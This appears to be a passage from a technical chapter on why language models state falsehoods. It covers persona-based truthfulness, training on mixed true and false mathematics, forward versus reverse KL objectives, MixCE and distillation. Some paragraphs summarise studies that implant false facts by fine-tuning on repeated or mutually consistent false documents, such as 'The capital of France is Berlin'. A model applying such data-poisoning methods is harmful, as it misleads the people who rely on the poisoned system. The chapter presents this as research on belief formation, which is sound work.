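The perfect predictor infers what kind of writer it is imitating. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that real models do something similar. Text on the web comes from many sources, which they call *agents*. No agent is right about everything, but those that are usually right may share other features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model can then group them into a truthful *persona*, infer from a text whether its writer belongs to the group, and continue the text accordingly. Joshi and colleagues count as true what most experts in a field agree on, and they do not consider fabrications.

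They first tested this on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model. They used a simple classifier to predict whether the model's answer to a TruthfulQA question would be true, based on its internal activations as it processed the question and before it began to answer. The classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.65, which is better than chance but far from reliable. They suggest that it picked up on the question's style or a false assumption in it.

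Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. According to an automated judge, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced them to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions brought no improvement, while a quarter of the TruthfulQA training examples worked about as well as the full set. Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning switched Alpaca to a persona it already had, rather than teaching it the answers.

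The leak in TruthfulQA weakens this evidence. A model fine-tuned on the true answers could have learned to begin with "no", which Joshi and colleagues note is often correct. Human judges found a rise from 32% to 58%. The automated judge's scores were 7 points higher than theirs before fine-tuning and 16 points higher after it, as we'd expect if part of the gain was in style. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers did carry over to these questions, lowering truthfulness from 54% to 31%.

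A second experiment avoids these problems because the researchers wrote all the training text themselves. They invented arithmetic operators with two meanings each and designated one meaning as true. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives 5, and its false meaning subtraction, which gives 1. Every equation began with the name of an agent, and each agent had its own probability of using the true meaning of each operator. The researchers then trained small networks from scratch to predict the next token.

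In one corpus, two agents were right at least 80% of the time on all four operators, and a third was wrong just as consistently. In another, each of the three agents was right about a different pair of operators, with little overlap, so no group was reliable overall. Both corpora also included four agents whose equations never used the fourth operator. The model trained on the first corpus extended these agents' records to the fourth operator, giving true answers for the agent that had always been right and false ones for the agent that had always been wrong. The model trained on the second corpus showed no clear pattern. It even gave false answers for the most reliable agent, because the agent that most resembled it was wrong about the fourth operator.

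Joshi and colleagues also looked for the answers inside the network trained on the first corpus. Just before the model answered, simple classifiers could identify the true result with 92–100% accuracy and the false result with 79–96%, whichever agent the equation belonged to. Classifiers trained to find the result of an unrelated operation reached at most 48% accuracy. The network seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the agent, much as the perfect predictor must with the question about coughing.

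The arithmetic experiment's conditions favour the hypothesis more than web text does. A token named the agent in every equation, both answers were equally easy to compute, and truthful agents agreed on nearly everything. On the web, the same writer can be careful about history and careless about medicine. The experiment also doesn't show which features define the persona in a real model. If a formal style is one of them, the model will treat a polished page of pseudoscience as truthful. Experiments that train small models on contradictory texts examine more closely what makes a model favour the true version.

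### Imitation and knowledge

Evans and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people will give answers that people find plausible, including false ones. GPT-3 got arithmetic wrong because it predicted its training text poorly, and a bigger model would fix that. They suggest that it repeated the superstition about mirrors because it predicted well, so scaling up would not help. They call this argument speculative, and its prediction about TruthfulQA scores has failed. Its claim about the training objective still holds, because the 80/20 example doesn't depend on model size.

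The other view is that nothing could predict varied text well without an accurate picture of the world. For example, whether coughing stops heart attacks affects clinical guidelines, survival statistics and the accounts of people who tried it, as well as direct answers to the question. A model that represents the truth can predict all of these better, because the myth helps only with texts that repeat it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues also present a version of this view. They expect larger models to develop a better implicit understanding of what makes claims true, and think that prompts or fine-tuning might bring out this understanding.

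The disagreement shrinks once we separate what a model has learned from what it states by default. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* calls these background knowledge and "truthful orientation". It reports that base models score well below chat models that do equally well on general tests of ability, and credits post-training with improving the orientation. In an example from *Evaluating Hallucinations in Chinese Large Language Models* (2023), the smallest Llama 2 base model states that if you tell a lie, "your nose grows longer", while the chat version replies that no scientific evidence supports this. The base model's answer is correct about Pinocchio, and whether such an answer is false depends on which world we take as the reference, as Liu and colleagues point out with the address of Sherlock Holmes.

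Prompting can improve a perfect predictor's accuracy only up to a limit. In the example with two kinds of site, a prompt that reads like an encyclopaedia raises the probability of a true answer from 80% to 98%, which is the accuracy of the encyclopaedia writers. A prompt that says its author is infallible would not raise it to 100%, because the corpus has no infallible authors and the claims of infallibility in it come mostly from fictional characters and salesmen.

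The picture of the world can also be incomplete. If two possible pasts differ only in what a certain Roman sentry ate one morning, and this made no difference to anything anyone ever wrote, the perfect predictor is the same in both, so it can't contain information about which meal he ate. A mistake that every writer shares may be easier to detect, because people may have recorded measurements that reflect the truth without understanding them. But log loss would reward a model for working out the truth only as a way to predict those measurements, and it would still reward repeating the mistake when a text addresses the question directly.

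Further training can do more than prompting because it changes the model's probabilities, whereas prompting only selects which writers the model imitates. A developer could train the perfect predictor to give the true answer 99% of the time after every opening, including on forums. Where the model already computes both the true and the false answer, as the arithmetic networks did, this training only has to change which one it outputs. The training also makes the model worse at predicting the original texts, raising its expected loss on them from 0.38 to 0.93 nats.

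## Training on conflicting true and false text

When half the texts on a question are right and half are wrong, a perfect predictor gives the true answer a probability of 50%, whatever the wrong texts say. A real network may depart from 50%, and it could favor the true answer. True statements tend to follow from one another, so a network might learn them more easily than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics texts, half of them wrong.

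The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each solved once correctly and once wrongly. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. Krestnikov produced the wrong solutions in two ways:

- With *random errors*, a program replaces a step with a plausible miscalculation, which might give 2x + 11. Each problem gets its own slip.
- With *coherent errors*, every problem of the same type follows the same false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer here is 2x + 5.

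Outside mathematics, random errors resemble misremembered dates, which vary from person to person, while coherent errors resemble a popular myth, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

### The trouble with comparing two answers

The usual test compares the probabilities a model gives to the right answer and to one wrong answer. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model looked strongly truthful by this test, giving the right answer a higher probability than a random error in 87.4% of cases.

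But suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers, and the model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any wrong one and wins every comparison, although the model has only matched the frequencies in its training text. If the errors are coherent, a single wrong answer gets the full 50% and the comparison is a tie. The test would therefore find a preference for truth over random errors even in a model that has no such preference.

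Krestnikov's program can produce only a limited number of wrong answers to each problem, so their probabilities can all be added up. The new measure is the right answer's probability divided by the combined probability of the right answer and all the wrong ones. In the example it is 50%, and it stays at 50% if the model has memorised which wrong answer the corpus gave. Any share above 50% is therefore a real preference for the right answer.

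On this measure, the right answer received 59.0% of the probability at 86 million parameters, and 77.6% when compared only with the wrong answer that appeared in the corpus. The table also includes a second corpus, in which each problem appears with only one solution, right or wrong.

| Parameters | Right answer beats one random error | Share against all random errors | Same share, second corpus | Share against one false rule, second corpus |
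|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

The smaller models are bad at algebra and spread probability over wrong answers that never appeared in their training data, so their low shares on the main corpus don't mean that they had a preference for falsehood. Even after training on a corpus with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the right answers a share of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% at 86 million. This weakness could hide a slight preference for truth, and one does appear on the second corpus from 12 million parameters. Krestnikov considers the effect established only at 86 million, where the two corpora agree.

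When the false solutions followed a coherent rule, the right answer's share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%, so the models did not favour the truth at any size. The share was below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which gives an imperfect model fewer tokens on which to lose probability. When the solutions were equally long, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

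The log loss can't explain the 59%, because its minimum is at 50% for both kinds of error. But assigning 59% to the right answer and 41% to the wrong one raises the loss by only 0.016 nats over an even split, so a network that happens to learn correct mathematics more easily can stay above 50% for a long time. The preference also persisted when wrong solutions outnumbered right ones. With four different random errors for every correct solution, matching the frequencies would give the right answer a probability of 20%, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. With coherent errors, by contrast, the smallest model favoured the false answer on 72% of problems when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and on 90% when 80% did.

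### The withdrawn explanation

The first version of the paper attributed the preference to compression. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules, so a network can store the rules instead of the answers, but it would have to store random errors one by one. If compression were the mechanism, a false system should lose more probability the longer its description is.

In one of Krestnikov's experiments, each wrong solution followed one of several false rules, chosen at random. Going from two rules to ten raised the right answer's success rate against a single wrong answer from 79.1% to 90.1%, but lowered its success rate against all the wrong answers from 47.8% to 38.7%. In a second experiment, a false rule used a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, a longer table raised the success rate against a single wrong answer from 55.6% to 71.8%, but lowered the rate against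 all of them from 55.6% to 51.3%. More rules or constants only made it harder for the model to predict which wrong answer was coming, which looked like a preference for truth when the right answer was compared with a single wrong one.

The November 2026 version withdraws the claims that the preference grows with the length of the false system's description, that it exists at every model size, and that coherent errors do better than true answers. Compression remains in the title, but as a motivation rather than a measured mechanism.

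One rule in the experiment with constants was an exception. A rule with one constant gives exactly one wrong answer per problem, like the other coherent rules, yet the right answer scored 55.6% against it at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. So models don't treat every consistent falsehood as equal to the truth, and Krestnikov leaves open which property of a rule decides this.

### Errors that the model can predict

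A further experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changed how the corpus picked one. The wrong answer was the correct product plus an offset from a table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined the offset. If a 3 always means "add 4", a network can learn to predict the mistake. In harder versions the offset depended on two or three digits, or on all the numbers in the problem. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters, on problems that were not in the training text:

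| What determines the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |
| One false rule for everything | 49.9% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% |

Errors determined by all the numbers follow a fixed rule, but no model learned it, and the result was the same as for random errors. A falsehood therefore counts as consistent only if the network can find the pattern. The main contrast held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. At that size, the right answer's share was 56.6% against random errors, 49.3% against one false rule and 43.7% against errors determined by one digit.

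Although the right answer's share was only 43%, it was still more probable than the wrong answer that the digit selected, with 65.1% of the probability the two shared. Together, these figures imply that the selected wrong answer held roughly 24% and the other wrong answers the remaining third. A model that had fully learned the pattern would have given those other wrong answers no probability. Krestnikov can't tell whether the low share reflects a shift towards the false system or just less confidence in the right answers. The corpora with random and with predictable errors also contained different problems, so one may have been harder to learn.

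### Ordinary text

Krestnikov also corrupted Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names, places, dates and similar items. When each item was always replaced with the same other one, the original and corrupted versions were about equally probable, and the original scored higher in 45.9–48.7% of comparisons. When the replacements were random, the original scored higher in about 70%. This number is hard to interpret because a typical paragraph had eight replaced items. There are far too many possible false versions to add up their probabilities, and a model that only matched frequencies would give the original a higher probability in nearly every comparison.

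A paragraph with a single replaced item has about 2,800 possible false versions, few enough to sum their probabilities. But a model trained on uncorrupted Wikipedia gave the original only 5.6% of the total probability, so this measure does not work for such paragraphs. The result for consistent falsehoods extends to ordinary text, but the preference for truth over random falsehoods has not been tested on it.

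The models are also small by current standards, and the preference may depend on the network's design. On new problems, a 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 gave the right answer 51.2% against random errors, while a model of nearly the same size with the newer Qwen3 design gave it 56.8%. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models.

### Scattered errors in other experiments

Scattered errors in training text can disappear from a model's answers even if training doesn't reward truth. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. After fine-tuning on the experts' texts, GPT-2 got more than 80% of the facts right with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The correct answer had only about a fifth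 of the probability, but that was more than any single mistake had. When tokens were sampled according to their probabilities, the model was only about as accurate as one expert. *Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of the greedy-decoding result for a single writer who sometimes answers at random.

Krestnikov's models behaved the same way. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of the problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with a coherent false rule. Random errors split their half of the probability among many wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most likely one without having more than half of the probability.

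In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), models learned to add longer and longer numbers by training on their own answers, some of which the researchers deliberately corrupted. Replacing an answer with a random number of the same length did less harm than changing its last digits by one or dropping some of them. The last two kinds of error don't follow a single false rule, but they are more predictable than random numbers, so the result fits Krestnikov's.

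### Consistent falsehoods in other experiments

Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic networks also kept both the true and the false meaning they had learned for each operator. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for such a conflict inside larger models. They continued the training of GPT-2 XL and three other models on biographies of invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as a university. They read off what the model would predict at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty fell steadily until about layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards zero in a model trained without the contradictions, but rose again in the model trained on both versions as probability moved to competing answers.

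Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied what makes a model prefer one of two conflicting versions of a fact. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on contradictory biographies, each attributed to a newspaper from one of two invented groups. For some people, they added more biographies supporting one group's version. They then tested the model on other people, about whom each group had published one biography. When the two groups had received equal support, the model favoured each about half the time. When one group had received more, the model also favoured that group's claims about the other people. Each fact had only two versions, so it is fair to compare only two answers here.

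Llama 2 also favoured newspaper style over the style of novels in 64% of comparisons, and good spelling over poor spelling in 60%. Li and colleagues think models learn which features of a text predict that other texts will agree with it. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of fine-tuning models on documents that assert a false fact, however, found that documents were much more effective when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, while their realism and the people and institutions they cited mattered little.

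Repeating a falsehood without contradicting it has an even stronger effect. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained eight models on 1,000 statements per fact, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Afterwards, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8–100% of direct tests. The added text didn't include the true capitals, but the models' original training data had included them many times.

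The false capitals had much less effect on related questions. In a guessing game, the models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital was among four named cities, and a fixed program used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The program chose the false capital in 2.7–21.3% of games, compared with 0.3–6.9% after training on true statements. It could correct one wrong answer per game, which makes the effect look smaller, but the models clearly did not treat Berlin as the capital in every task.

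Truth may have an advantage over a consistent falsehood when the corpus contains evidence against the falsehood. A false rule for expanding brackets is easy to keep consistent in a corpus that only expands brackets. When Krestnikov added checks that drew on other kinds of problem, the right answer beat the false rule in 60.5% of comparisons at 86 million parameters, up from 51.4%. This only hints that contradicting evidence helps, because the comparison used one wrong answer and the share was not measured.

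Log loss itself filters out neither scattered errors nor shared falsehoods. Scattered errors fade because networks learn them less well and because greedy decoding passes over them. Shared falsehoods that the network can learn, such as the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, usually persist. They would also be hard to remove by looking for texts that disagree with one another, because the wrong texts all agree.

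Abreu and colleagues describe how a model can learn the truth even when most people share a misconception. In another of their experiments, experts wrote mostly about the subjects they knew, and the model could then become much more accurate than any of them. This would work for a real myth only if the people who know better wrote about it more often than those who believe it.

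## Forward and reverse KL divergence as training objectives

A model can state a falsehood that no writer ever wrote, because it can combine parts of two true sentences. How readily it does so depends on the direction in which the training objective compares the model with the data. With P for the data and Q for the model, as before, the two directions are

forward KL = Σ P(x) ln (P(x) / Q(x))

reverse KL = Σ Q(x) ln (Q(x) / P(x))

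Log-loss training minimises forward KL. Both forward and reverse KL are zero only when the model matches the data exactly, but they penalise mistakes differently. Forward KL averages over the data, so it is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to a text in the data. Reverse KL averages over the model's own output, so it is infinite if the model can produce a text that never appears in the data.

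The same asymmetry holds for less extreme mistakes. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1% to a text whose probability in the data is one in a million. That text adds 0.092 nats to the reverse KL and almost nothing to the forward KL. If the two probabilities are swapped, the text adds 0.092 nats to the forward KL and almost nothing to the reverse KL. Researchers therefore call forward KL *mass-covering* and reverse KL *mode-seeking*, a mode being a peak of the distribution. *E²-OPSD* (2026), a paper on models that learn from their own output, describes the contrast as coverage against concentration.

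### Ann and Bob

Suppose half the texts in a corpus read "Ann was born in March" and the other half "Bob was born in July". A very small model picks a name and a month but can't link them, so it writes "Ann" with probability a and "March" with probability b after either name. The four possible sentences then have probabilities ab, a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and (1 − a)(1 − b).

Only the two true sentences occur in the data, so only they contribute to the forward KL:

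forward KL = ½ ln (½ / ab) + ½ ln (½ / ((1 − a)(1 − b)))

= −ln 2 − ½ ln (a(1 − a)) − ½ ln (b(1 − b))

Both a(1 − a) and b(1 − b) are largest at ½, where each equals ¼. The minimum is therefore −ln 2 + ln 4 = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At this minimum, the model gives each of the four sentences probability ¼, so half of its output is false.

Reverse KL is infinite if the model puts any probability on "Ann was born in July" or "Bob was born in March". For it to be finite, a(1 − b) and (1 − a)b must both be zero, so a and b are either both 1 or both 0. If both are 1, the model always writes "Ann was born in March", and the divergence is 1 × ln (1 / ½), which is again ln 2.

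| | Data | Forward KL optimum | Reverse KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann was born in March | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Ann was born in July | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bob was born in March | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Bob was born in July | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Forward KL | | 0.69 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | | infinite | 0.69 |

The reverse KL optimum could equally be a model that writes "Bob was born in July" every time. Either way, the model never writes anything false and never mentions the other person. Log-loss training would not produce such a model, because the model's loss on half the corpus would be infinite. The theorem by Kalai and colleagues on the errors of base models does not rule it out, because the model is badly calibrated, giving 100% probability to a sentence that makes up only half the data.

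The gap in accuracy widens with more people. If twelve people were born in twelve different months and the model still can't link names to months, the forward KL optimum is right one time in twelve, while the reverse KL optimum always produces the same true sentence. Each divergence is ln 12, or 2.48 nats, at its own optimum.

The infinite penalties become finite if the corpus contains some mistakes. Suppose 2% of the texts mix up the two months, 1% for each false sentence. The forward KL optimum still puts a quarter of the probability on each sentence. The reverse KL optimum puts 95% on one of the true sentences and about 4.7% on the two false ones together, so even this model produces false sentences more often than the corpus's 2%.

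### When the two objectives differ

A model that can link names to months fits the original corpus exactly, so both divergences are zero and all its output is true. The direction of the divergence matters only when the model can't match the data, either because it is too small or because it has not learned enough.

Zhang, Bird and colleagues (2019), in *Variational f-divergence Minimization*, compared forward and reverse KL on points in space rather than text. When the data have several separate peaks and the model is a single bell curve, forward KL gives the curve the mean and variance of all the data, so the curve puts probability in the gaps between the peaks. Reverse KL fits the curve to one peak. But when they used reverse KL to train a neural network on data with seven peaks, the network covered all seven. To do this, they had to blur the data with random noise, which they reduced during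 training.

The blurring was necessary because reverse KL requires the probability of each model output under the data, which a finite dataset doesn't supply. Forward KL needs only the model's probability for texts in the corpus, which the model can compute. If corpus frequencies stand in for the probability of a sentence in human writing, every new sentence has a probability of zero, and only models that recite the corpus have a finite reverse KL. Blurring helps with images because a slightly altered picture is still a reasonable picture, but changing a birthday by one day makes it false.

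The Ann and Bob example also makes reverse KL look better than it is, because the model chooses its own subject. If a user asks when Bob was born, the model that always writes "March" will answer "March". Suppose developers train the model on questions, half about Ann and half about Bob, so that it controls only the month. The reverse KL is then infinite for every value of b, because each month is false for one of the two people. If 2% of the answers in the data are mistaken, the reverse KL is finite and has its minimum at b = ½, as forward KL does. Under both objectives, a model that has to answer without knowing the answer guesses evenly between the two months.

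The objectives also lead to different behavior if the model may abstain. In the example of Ines Varga's birthday, if 2% of writers abstain and the rest give the right date, log loss makes the model abstain 2% of the time. Under reverse KL, any date the model might give is wrong for some of the people it can't tell apart, so only abstaining every time keeps the divergence finite, at ln(1/0.02), or 3.91 nats. For Einstein, whose date the model has learned, reverse KL makes it match the data and abstain 2% of the time. Under reverse KL, abstention would thus depend on what the model has learned, which isn't the case under log loss.

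This result is sensitive to errors in the data. If 2% of answers are abstentions, 97% give the right date and 1% are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the model that minimizes reverse KL abstains only 66% of the time when asked about Ines Varga. Training this way also requires the probability of each date for each person, so the developer must already have a source for the birthdays.

### Whether mass-covering explains hallucination

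Aboulalaâ attributes hallucination to the combination of mass-covering and a training objective with no term for truth. On this account, a network must give some probability to every training text and can't do so without also giving some to similar texts, so it can produce sentences that are plausible but false.

Part of the argument needs correcting. Aboulalaâ writes that forward KL places "zero penalty" on probability that the model gives to texts outside the data. It is true that the sum has no term for such texts. But the model's probabilities add up to one, so whatever it gives to false sentences it takes from true ones. If a model gives a share e of its probability to texts that the data never contain and otherwise matches the data perfectly, the forward KL is −ln (1 − e):

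| Share of output outside the data | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

The 50% row is the Ann and Bob model. It does pay for its false sentences, and training would remove them if the model could link names to months. The penalty is weak rather than absent, and a share of 1% costs so little that training has little reason to remove it. (Experiments have measured how much probability real models leave on implausible tokens.)

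With that correction, the explanation holds when a model fabricates an answer because it lacks the fact, such as Ines Varga's birthday. It fails when the model fits the data exactly, because the model then has no excess probability to misplace.

Reverse KL would not help with imitated falsehoods, which are already in the data, and could do harm. Suppose 80% of texts answer a question with a myth and 20% with the truth, and a limited model can give only one answer. The reverse KL is 0.22 nats if the model always gives the myth and 1.61 nats if it always gives the truth. Reverse KL keeps a model close to what people usually write, so it is useful only where that is true.

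Mass-covering also lets a model write valid sentences that were not in its training text, as Aboulalaâ points out. A model that has read "Ann opened the door" and "Bob closed the window" can write "Ann closed the window", which is fine in a story. The same recombination mixes up people's birthdays, and the probabilities alone don't show which details can be recombined without creating a falsehood.

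### MixCE

Several researchers have tried to get some of the benefit of reverse KL from an ordinary corpus. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, combined the log loss with a reversed version of it:

−η Σ P(x) ln Q(x) − (1 − η) Σ Q(x) ln P(x)

Here η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. The second sum is reverse KL without the part that rewards varied output, so on its own it would make the model always produce the single most probable text.

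Since P is unknown, the method replaces ln P(x) in the second sum with P(x). The sum then becomes Σ P(x)Q(x), which can be estimated by averaging Q(x) over texts from the corpus. After one more approximation, the method differs from ordinary training only by multiplying the gradient for each token by η + (1 − η)q, where q is the probability the model already gave to that token. Tokens the model gave a higher probability therefore get more weight.

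In the earlier example, where 60% of writers continue a sentence with "sofa" and 40% with "couch", a mixture with η = 0.1 raises the optimal probability of "sofa" from 60% to 84%. For Ines Varga's birthday, the mixture has almost no effect. The dates are all equally likely, so none gains on the others, and the optimal abstention rate rises only from 2% to 2.4%. MixCE shifts probability toward continuations the model already rates as more likely, but the corpus still contains no information about which of the model's guesses are wrong.

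Zhang and colleagues first tested the objectives on artificial languages, where they knew the true probabilities. In one with 20 tokens, half of all transitions between tokens were impossible. Training with reverse KL left about a nineteenth as much probability on the impossible transitions as forward KL did, but the model was about 180 times as far from the true distribution overall, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. A mixture of both KL divergences was closer to the true distribution than either alone. The approximate version that works without P was usually only slightly better than log loss, and with 1,000 tokens the two were nearly identical.

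They then fine-tuned GPT-2 models of three sizes on Wikipedia text, web pages and stories. For the largest model on Wikipedia text:

| | Log loss | MixCE | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 18.24 | 23.44 | – |
| Diversity (share of distinct word sequences) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mauve (similarity to human text, at most 1) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 |

MixCE made the model worse at predicting text but better at generating it when tokens were sampled from its full distribution. In blind comparisons, people preferred its Wikipedia-style text 135 times and the log-loss model's 85 times, with 95 ties. They also preferred its web text, by 139 to 79, but they preferred the log-loss model's stories by 119 to 111. Much of MixCE's advantage disappeared when sampling excluded the least probable tokens, using a tuned cut-off. On Wikipedia text, the Mauve scores were then 0.96 for log loss and 0.97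 for MixCE.

The raters judged fluency, coherence, informativeness and sense, but nobody checked facts. Zhang and colleagues write that the output still contains false statements and that they are not sure the method improves factuality.

### Learning from a teacher model

In *distillation*, a small model, the student, learns to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher can compute a probability for any text, including text the student has just generated, so it supplies the values of P that a corpus lacks. Developers can then minimise either divergence. In *on-policy* distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes.

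*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that reverse KL suits a student model too small to copy everything its teacher does, because it lets the student concentrate on the behaviours it can represent, while forward KL pushes the student to cover them all. The paper also shows that common versions of reverse-KL distillation, which compare the two models one token at a time, can fall short of the best result over whole sequences.

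In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), the teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. These gains came largely from letting students learn from their own text. They are sometimes read as evidence for reverse KL, but these comparisons used forward KL for summarisation and arithmetic and a blend close to forward KL for translation.

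Agarwal and colleagues compared the two divergences directly in distillation. Switching from forward to reverse KL made summaries less diverse and often better when the student sampled tokens at random, but made little difference with greedy decoding. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL for instruction tuning, which covers many kinds of task, and the researchers suggest that it helped the student focus on the main point of an instruction. In translation, blends of the two did better than either alone. The researchers also warn that distillation alone might not make summaries more factually consistent, since large teachers hallucinate too, and they added reinforcement learning with a reward for consistency.

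Results from 2026 are consistent about how the two objectives affect diversity, but not about how they affect quality. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL raised the entropy of the student's predictions and reverse KL lowered it. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, reverse KL slightly improved the student's accuracy and forward KL reduced it, although the paper suggests that the difference in entropy may largely explain this. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), the teacher was highly uncertain about 18.5% of tokens, but the student trained with reverse KL was that uncertain about only 6.8%. A student that has lost its teacher's uncertainty may give one confident answer where the teacher would have spread probability across several, so less varied output isn't necessarily more truthful.

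Forward KL did better in two other comparisons. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), student models trained with it on science questions scored higher at most checkpoints and had higher entropy at all of them, though the two implementations differed in more than the direction of the KL. In *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model learned from a version of itself that had received a hint about strategy. It averaged 52.1% across four sets of mathematics problems with forward KL and 50.9% with reverse KL. *Beyond Trajectory Imitation* suggests that reverse KL would make the model abandon other strategies that also work. The gap is small, however, and reverse KL was slightly ahead on one of the four sets.

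Few of these experiments measure factual knowledge. Shi, Matusevych and Nissim (2024), in *Choosy Babies Need One Coach*, distilled models with 58 million parameters using both objectives. On a test of basic world knowledge, every version scored between 49.9% and 51.2%, about chance. Models this small learn very few facts, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), students learned with reverse KL from teachers that had acquired either a new skill or new facts. All four models tested learned the skill almost perfectly, with more than 95% of their outputs exactly right. On the facts, no model got beyond about 30%, and the reverse KL levelled off well above zero. The remaining gap was concentrated where the answer depended on a fact the student did not know. There the teacher was confident, while the student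 spread its probability over answers it could not tell apart. The calculation for Ann and Bob gives the same even guess when the model has to answer. Reverse KL penalises wrong answers heavily, but that doesn't help a student that can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Valid output and breadth

A branch of learning theory studies the same tension without reference to any training objective. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) imagined a generator that sees valid texts one at a time. The generator has a list of possible sets of valid texts but no indication of which set is the real one. They proved that for any such list, even an infinite one, some method eventually produces only new, valid texts. Their method retreats to smaller and smaller sets, so it may end up producing very few of the valid texts. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*,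 proved that for most lists no next-token model can both avoid invalid texts and cover all the valid ones. The first requirement corresponds to keeping the reverse KL finite, and the second to keeping the forward KL finite.

Later results depend on how one measures breadth. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, recall their earlier proof that a generator can always stay valid and still cover half of the valid texts, counted along a fixed ranking. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the examples it is shown may use up the rest. But if the generator must also cover a fair share of every large region of texts, some lists force that share to zero. Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, add deadlines by which the generator must produce the higher-ranked texts. Generators that eventually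 stop making errors can then fail completely, while those whose error rate only shrinks towards zero can still cover half if the deadlines are loose enough. But Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, construct collections for which no amount of hallucination allows the generator to cover more.

These theorems describe the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the examples or the distribution behind them. The collections are also often built to be difficult, so the theorems don't predict how often a chatbot will get a birthday wrong. They do show what a generator misses when it sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears for every countable list if the generator also sees texts labelled as invalid. For Ann and Bob, such a label would mark "Ann was born in July" as false. The small model can't link names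 to months, so it still couldn't use the label without giving up one of the two people. A larger model that simply hadn't learned the dates could use it.

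## Probability that leaks onto implausible tokens

Even a model that predicts Ann's birthday correctly gives some probability to "Ann was born in teapot", because the softmax never outputs exactly zero. Suppose that only one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 makes sense, and that all the others have equal scores. To keep their combined probability at 1%, the right token's score must be 15.4 higher than theirs. Each wrong token then has a probability of about one in five million, but there are 49,999 of them. Further training widens the gap only slowly, because a leak this small adds little to the loss.

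The scores also depend on one another. The network turns the text so far into a list of D numbers, the *hidden vector*, and its output layer stores a list of D numbers for each token. A token's score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists. D is much smaller than the vocabulary. In one group of models described below, D is at most 4,096 and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens.

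### Hot, cold and warm

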